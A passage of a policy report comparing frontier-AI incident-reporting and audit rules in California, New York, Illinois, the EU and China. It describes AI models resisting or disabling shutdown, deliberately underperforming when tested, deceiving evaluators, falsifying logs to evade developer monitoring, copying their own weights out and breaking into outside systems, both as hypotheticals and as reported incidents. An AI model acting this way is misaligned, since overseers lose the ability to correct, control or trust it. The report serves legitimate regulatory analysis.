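Because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these, a developer could describe its use of outside evaluators by saying that it rarely uses them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the general approach, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, which might be out of date before they took effect, but a less convincing reason to have no minimum at all. The legislature could have required every developer to test for a few dangerous behaviours and let developers choose the methods.

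The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. SB 53 adds a duty to follow the framework, and a company that breaks its own can be fined. A later section covers a complaint about OpenAI's compliance.

A company can also change its framework without official approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a developer finds that a new model exceeds the level at which its framework requires extra safeguards. The text does not appear to prohibit the developer from raising that level, releasing the model, and publishing its reasons up to 30 days later. Having to publish the change may deter some companies, but the public would learn of it after the release.

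### Transparency reports

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report's basic contents are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

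Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. These summaries can form part of a "system card", the document that companies usually publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

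The report is due at release, so the state has no time to examine a model beforehand. This may be tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can withdraw it if the report reveals a problem. But publishing a model's weights also counts as releasing it under SB 53, so the report on an open-weight model may appear only once the model can no longer be recalled.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects a company that makes an honest mistake about a difficult judgement. It could also make violations hard to prove, because the company usually has the best evidence of what it believed at the time.

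### Risks from internal use

Large developers must send Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. This is the only regular report that California officials receive about unreleased models, but the law gives developers a lot of discretion.

A developer may replace the default three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing, and it does not need the agency's agreement. The agency receives only a summary of the assessment, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full version. The phrase "any assessment" also suggests that a developer that has made no assessments does not have to send anything. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework. But it decides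 how often it makes these assessments and how thorough they are.

Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to other parts of government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The agency does not have to discuss them in its annual report. If a summary alarmed an official at Cal OES, the law would not give the agency any particular way to respond.

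### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, has four categories of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
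4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Incidents involving model weights, catastrophic risks or loss of control are reportable only once harm has happened. Deception is the only category reportable before then, and only if the behaviour shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The law does not define loss of control.

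Each condition on deception excludes something an authority might want to know about. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. It must be trying to subvert controls or monitoring, though the law does not specify how to establish what a model was trying to do. It must also use deception, so openly ignoring a restriction does not count.

Some examples show how narrow the categories are:

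- A criminal group steals the weights of an unreleased model, and nobody is injured. The developer does not have to report the theft, unless it leads to a catastrophe.
- A model leaves its test environment and copies itself to outside servers without hiding anything. Engineers delete the copies the next day. This is not reportable either, because it involves neither deception nor injury.
- During ordinary work, a model alters its logs so that the developer's monitoring software will not notice that it has given itself wider access. This is deception of the right kind, but the developer must still decide whether it demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

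If the model altered the same logs in a test designed to provoke deception, the developer would not have to report it. This exception makes sense because developers run such tests to find bad behaviour, and a duty to report every result would overwhelm Cal OES with reports and might discourage testing. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, so it would not seem to apply if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of, say, its programming ability.

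The narrowness of these categories became important when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and California has since revised its law.

### Deadlines and contents

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

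The 24-hour rule is of limited use for loss of control because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If engineers lost control of a model that was about to interfere with a hospital's equipment, but nobody was hurt yet and the model had not deceived them, the event might not meet any of the four definitions. SB 53 would then not clearly require the engineers to call for help, even though they would have good reason to.

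The official reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. SB 53 does not require the developer to explain the cause, the safeguards that failed, whether the danger continues, or what it has done to prevent a repeat. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more but does not have to.

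A short form makes sense in the first few days, when a company may not know much and its engineers have more urgent work. Its weakness is that SB 53 does not require a fuller report later. Cal OES must review the reports, but the law does not give it power to demand records, question staff or examine the model. The legislature wrote that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". SB 53 provides for the monitoring, but any response would have to rely on other powers.

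Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES does not have to review their reports. Public reports could matter if a victim notices an incident before the developer does.

### Who may read the reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

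From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. Only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations, and many incidents would be easy to recognise from a detailed description. To keep a company anonymous, officials may have to leave out most of the details that would help other developers avoid the same failure. If Cal OES reports no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none happened, developers missed them, or the definitions excluded them.

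California may eventually receive fewer reports. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal rule that is at least as strict on incident reporting, and developers can then comply by following that rule instead. The federal rule does not have to require that California receive any reports. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could affect reports about models that companies build for national security.

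### Penalties

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can bring a case. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

A single maximum fine of $1 million would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, with revenue just over $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost a company more than the fine. But a company that expected a truthful report to delay an important product could decide that staying silent was worth a $1 million fine. Employees who know about the incident may therefore deter concealment more than the fine does.

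### Protection for employees

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from using a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem, but not to Cal OES or the press.

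An employee who sues for retaliation must show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

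Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation. The company shares the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a disclosure does not see it.

The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and happens to notice one concealing its actions may not. The definition does not mention contractors.

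Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. That leaves a gap when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, which could easily happen because SB 53 allows a company to release a hazardous model that it has described honestly. A safety tester who reported the danger would have specific protection, while an engineer in a different role might have to show that the company had broken some other law.

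### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law.

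The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's 2025 definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gaps. The main difference is that developers must report sooner, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has.

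The second part of that rule may matter more than the shorter deadline. Suppose engineers find altered logs on 1 March, have good reason by 3 March to believe that a model deceived them in a reportable way, and confirm it on 12 March. The report is due in New York on 6 March. In California, it is due on 18 March if "discovering" the incident means forming a reasonable belief, or 27 March if it means confirming it. New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

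Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. Developers must submit their summaries about internal use every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule, and the office may share those summaries with other government bodies. If the office accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, developers must still send it copies of their federal reports.

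The office can also make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. One example in the statute is information about what happens after an incident. This power could arguably extend to near misses, which would let New York fill some of the gaps in the definitions without a new statute. It is unclear how broadly the office will use the power, especially as Hochul wanted the law to match California's.

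New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" that identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the programme. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The statement contains no assessment of any model, and the statute gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than a licensing system. Its practical value is that it gives officials contacts at each company.

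The act has no whistleblower provisions and does not require audits. Earlier versions included both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. It uses the same definitions. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred. Because the attorney general, who can sue, receives the report directly, enforcement does not depend on the emergency agency passing it on.

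Illinois's SB 315 copies New York's disclosure statement but requires companies to renew it every year. It protects the same narrow group of employees as California's law and lets them report directly to the emergency management agency as well as the attorney general. It does not include California's special rules on the burden of proof and legal fees. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

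| | California (2025 text) | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
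| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual incident summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate nationwide. A company that has to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California. But the states have not created a shared database or a single form, and each agency will see only what developers send it or other officials choose to pass on. An event that none of the three states defines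 as an incident can also go unreported in all of them.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement revives an idea from SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the approach of the California and New York laws as "trust but verify", but neither law gives officials many ways to verify, apart from using evidence an attorney general might obtain in a lawsuit. An auditor would have access to evidence that officials in those states do not routinely see.

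A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises or restricting their notes.

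The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The report must explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

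The audit mostly covers procedure. For example, a framework might require the company to test whether a model can copy itself to other machines, and to get a director's approval if it succeeds more than half the time. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and that the director signed if required. The auditor would not have to decide whether the test was any good, or whether a model that succeeds 40% of the time is safe to release, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

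The audit may sometimes touch on substance. It covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found internal results that contradicted a company's public claims would have reason to report the contradiction. Procedural failures can also be dangerous in themselves. A company that skips its own tests when a product is late has a problem whether or not the tests are well designed, and outsiders currently have little chance of finding out.

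Qualified auditors may also be scarce. SB 315 requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and many of those people work for the developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half from the law's passage to build that expertise.

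The audit does not directly cover incident reporting, because that duty is in a different section of the act. The framework must describe a procedure for identifying incidents, so an auditor would check whether the company followed it, but would have no separate duty to search for unreported incidents. Illinois set a higher standard for any federal substitute for its own rule, which it will accept only if the substitute requires independent audits of both a developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting.

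## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Frontier developers have to report far more to the European Union than to any US state. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives a detailed risk report on each new model, and since August 2026 it has had the power to act on these reports. But the AI Act's definition of a reportable incident fits loss of control poorly, which the Commission has tried to fix with non-binding guidance.

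### Who has to report

Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market, wherever they are based. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold described earlier has them. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is just as capable.

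These companies have four duties, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as follows:

- evaluate the model to identify and reduce systemic risks
- assess and mitigate those risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware

Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

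The Act exempts many freely licensed models from some paperwork, but open-weight models with systemic risk get no special treatment. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties only if its retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so, as in California, whoever removes them would rarely have to report anything.

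### What signing the Code means

Article 55 gives few details. For example, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not give a number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the details in its chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy the European Commission by other means. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission will focus on checking whether they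 follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine if they do.

CSET's description of the signatories' advantage as a "presumption of conformity" seems too strong. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and under the Commission's guidelines, the presumption comes only from following formal technical standards, which do not exist yet.

Meta still has to report serious incidents, but because it refused to sign the Code, the Code's deadlines do not apply to it. If Meta took three weeks to report one, the Commission would have to show that this was an undue delay.

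### Loss of control as a named risk

The Code requires signatories to examine four systemic risks for every covered model, whether or not they have seen any sign of them. One is loss of control, and the others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For loss of control, a model might reach a tier when it can copy itself to another company's servers without help. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail.

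Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and, where necessary, hold the model back or recall it. SB 53 contains no such rule. A signatory that honestly reported a risk it judged unacceptable but released the model anyway would break the Code.

The Code's weakness is that each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. The signatory has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, which is more than California requires, but the Code does not set a maximum level of risk. A company under commercial pressure might choose lenient risk tiers, and methods for measuring loss of control are not yet developed enough for an official to prove easily that the tiers are wrong.

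### The framework and the model report

The AI Office receives two main documents before or around a model's release. The first is the safety framework, which sets out the tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and who in the company is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Neither SB 53 nor the legislation modeled on it requires this forecast.

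A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The office should therefore have it about a week before release. The signatory reviews the framework every year, or sooner if, for instance, a near miss suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable.

The second document is the model report, which is much closer to a safety case than California's transparency report. Samwald and colleagues require it to include:

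- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which the justification would fail
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, and how the developer obtained them
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using one
- the safeguards and their limitations
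- plans for developing the model further over the next six months

The random samples let officials check a developer's interpretation. If a company reports that a model failed a test of self-replication, an official can read some of the attempts and see whether the model lacked the skill, misunderstood the task or hardly tried. But five samples will often miss rare behaviour. If a model deceived its testers in 2% of runs, five random samples would have just under a 10% chance of including at least one such run (1 − 0.98^5). The AI Office can ask for more, and 100 samples would raise the chance to about 87%.

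The report is due by the time the model enters the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, provided it submits its justification and any major changes in the risks without delay. The office might then receive the test results three weeks after release. It does not have to approve the report in either case. As in California, the report may arrive too late for an open-weight model.

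One of the Code's example safeguards, staged access, would help here because it includes not offering the weights for download at first. The Code also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them by retraining, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. Applied strictly, this requirement would make it hard to justify publishing the weights of a model whose safety depends on trained refusals. The Code's security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, so they become weaker as open models improve.

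Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and whenever they have reason to think that their justification no longer holds. A near miss can be such a reason, so the AI Office may learn of one through an updated report even if nobody has to file an incident report. The Code asks for this update within a "reasonable" time but sets no deadline.

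The public sees much less than the AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential. The Code's signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Incident reports

The Code sets deadlines according to what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
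| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code is closer to New York's law than to California's on this point.

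The first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company lacks some of this information, it must record what is missing. The company then sends an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

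Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has copied its weights to an outside server. The first report is due by 6 March. If the developer files it that day, the next report is due by 3 April, and if the developer resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

The final report must include a root-cause analysis that identifies which outputs led to the incident, what inputs and other factors produced them, and which safeguards failed or the model or its users bypassed. It must also describe related patterns, such as data on near misses. California requires none of this, so an EU report, if filed, is far more likely than a California one to help an authority understand why a model escaped control.

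The Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm network act legal pointed out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template had no field to show whether a report was initial, intermediate or final. The omission is small but awkward, because the system is built around follow-up.

### An escape that harms nobody

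All of this depends on whether an event counts as a "serious incident". The Act defines the term as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, traces the problem to the Act's original scope, which covered only AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software for screening job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the Act's terms, a model is a component, essentially a set of weights, and a system is a product built around it. The new rules required developers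 to report serious incidents, but nobody adapted the definition of a serious incident to models.

The definition works reasonably well for a faulty medical device but badly for a model that escapes its developer's control, because the escape itself is not on the list. In the earlier example, where engineers delete the model's outside copies the next day, nobody dies, no power station stops and no property is damaged. LawAI adds that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude much of the damage from hacking. An escaped model that took people's personal data might breach their fundamental rights, but a regulator would have to show this case by case.

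The Act covers much smaller harms than SB 53's catastrophic risks, but it still requires harm, so a near miss does not count.

### The Commission's broader reading

The European Commission addressed part of this gap in its guidelines. It considers that the reporting duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, because such breaches bear on two of the other duties in Article 55: to reduce systemic risks and to keep the model secure. The Code's five-day deadline covers the same events. The Code's other three deadlines match the Act's deadlines for high-risk AI systems, but the five-day deadline has no counterpart there.

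It is less clear whether the broader reading covers a model that attacks someone else, because a breach "related to the model" could mean only an attack on the model. LawAI argues that such cases are covered, because the word "self-exfiltration" shows that the model can be the attacker and because the Code separately requires developers to address cyberattacks carried out with their models. This argument is persuasive, though a company's lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite.

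Neither document settles the matter. The guidelines state that they do not bind developers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code is voluntary, and its glossary says that the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. The Act defines "serious incident," so a signatory could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four listed harms.

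LawAI thinks the Commission is right. The court considers a law's purpose and context as well as its wording, and the purpose of incident reporting is to tell regulators about dangers that only developers can see. The Commission is also the only enforcer of these rules, so a company that ignored its interpretation would risk an investigation and an expensive court case. But the definition is explicit, and a company facing a large fine could fairly object that legislators could have included cyberattacks but did not.

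Even if the court agreed with the Commission, the duty would not cover some losses of control, because the guidelines add only cybersecurity breaches to the Act's four harms. The table compares three events in which nobody is hurt and no infrastructure fails.

| Event | The Act's definition | The Commission's reading | California's 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies its weights to an outside server | Not reportable | Reportable | Only if it deceived its developer and materially increased catastrophic risk |
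| A model breaks into another company's servers | Probably not reportable | Arguably reportable | Same conditions |
| A model falsifies its logs to hide its actions from its developer | Not reportable | Only if this amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

The third event is the most specific to loss of control, and California's law may be broader on this point than the EU's rules. LawAI wants the AI Office to amend its guidelines so that developers must report when any of the Code's four systemic risks materialises or materially increases, including near misses that reveal such an increase. It argues that the Act's current text could support this.

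In the meantime, companies seem to be deciding for themselves which incidents to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but according to LawAI it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. It proposes rewarding companies that report, for instance by promising to treat them as acting in good faith, much as aviation regulators protect people who report safety problems.

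### Models that never reach the market

The Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

Several passages suggest that the duties extend further. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and counts everything the developer later builds from that run as the same model. The Act would therefore cover an unreleased version of a model that is already on sale. The developer of a model headed for the EU market would also have duties during its development. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, although a recital only helps courts interpret a law and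 cannot create a duty by itself.

The guidelines also count internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a coding model to write most of the software behind a commercial chatbot might qualify. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it does not cover models with systemic risk.

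None of these passages clearly covers the hardest case, a model that a company trains in a separate run, uses only for research on computers outside the EU, and never intends to sell. If such a model attacked a European hospital and no released model was involved, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report under Article 55. LawAI recommends extending the duty to internal models whenever the effects within the EU are substantial, but doubts whether the current text allows this.

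SB 53 covers internal use better on paper, since it expressly requires summaries of the risks. The EU gets some of the same information indirectly, because a model report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. But reports cover only models entering the market, so a company could keep a stronger model in-house for a year without filing a report on it.

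### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which left these duties in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, lists 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a rule already in force, such as Article 55. The main delays, of 12 to 16 months, affect high-risk AI systems.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or group of companies, develops both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that developers of high-risk systems in this category must report serious incidents directly to the office. A single authority can then compare a product's failures with what it knows about the underlying model, although most of these reports will not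 arrive for some time because of the delay.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 8 July, shortly before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. LawAI, writing after both events, found that the amended Act still defined serious incidents only for AI systems.

### Powers and their first use

The Commission uses the AI Office to exercise the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order recalls, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release. The Commission can intervene in particular cases, but developers do not need a licence or approval to release a model.

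Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The AI Office soon began using its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reported that the requests went to more than 30 developers, some about the safety and security of the most advanced models and others about copyright. On 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according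 to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the EU AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies' models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. It had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

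These requests show one advantage over the US state laws. The AI Office can ask about an event even if the developer had no duty to report it, so the narrow definition matters less once officials know about the event. But they may never learn of an incident that a company keeps to itself. The requests also depend on the Act applying to the models involved, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether it does. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine, a restriction or a recall under these powers.

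## China and South Korea

China and South Korea both recognise loss of control as a danger. Chinese officials have described it in some detail in a non-binding framework, while China's binding incident rules cover cybersecurity in general and were not written for AI models. South Korea has one AI statute with a compute threshold, which requires developers above the threshold to manage risks and report the results to the government.

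### How official Chinese documents describe loss of control

The main Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has updated it every September since 2024. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage from the framework that does not rule out a sudden leap in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, with the risk of its "vying with humanity for control".

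*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix that recommends human control at critical stages of an AI system, so that people make the final decision. The appendix also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

None of this is compulsory. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as guidance, and the regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the committee. Version 2.0 may still matter, because China tends to turn such guidance into standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within about a year. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations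 to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

A standard on loss of control would need a definition, and China does not have a settled one either. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and uses the ordinary meaning of the term. That meaning covers both a thing no longer behaving as its rules or people intend and people losing the ability to manage it, which is about as broad as the wording in the EU's Code of Practice.

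Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 2.0 had warned about a possible future, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the ordinary safety risks of models, next to false outputs and injected instructions. Its examples include models that gain system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions.

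A box in the text then describes cases that the industry has reported, but names no companies. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after they were told to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, exploited flaws in the test environment to escape it and break into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety tests.

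Version 3.0 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It is no more binding than version 2.0. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed by China Central Television for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow.

### China's rules on reporting incidents

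The binding duty to report comes from national measures on cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued on 11 September 2025 and put into effect on 1 November. According to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the measures apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one. That would include an AI developer operating in China.

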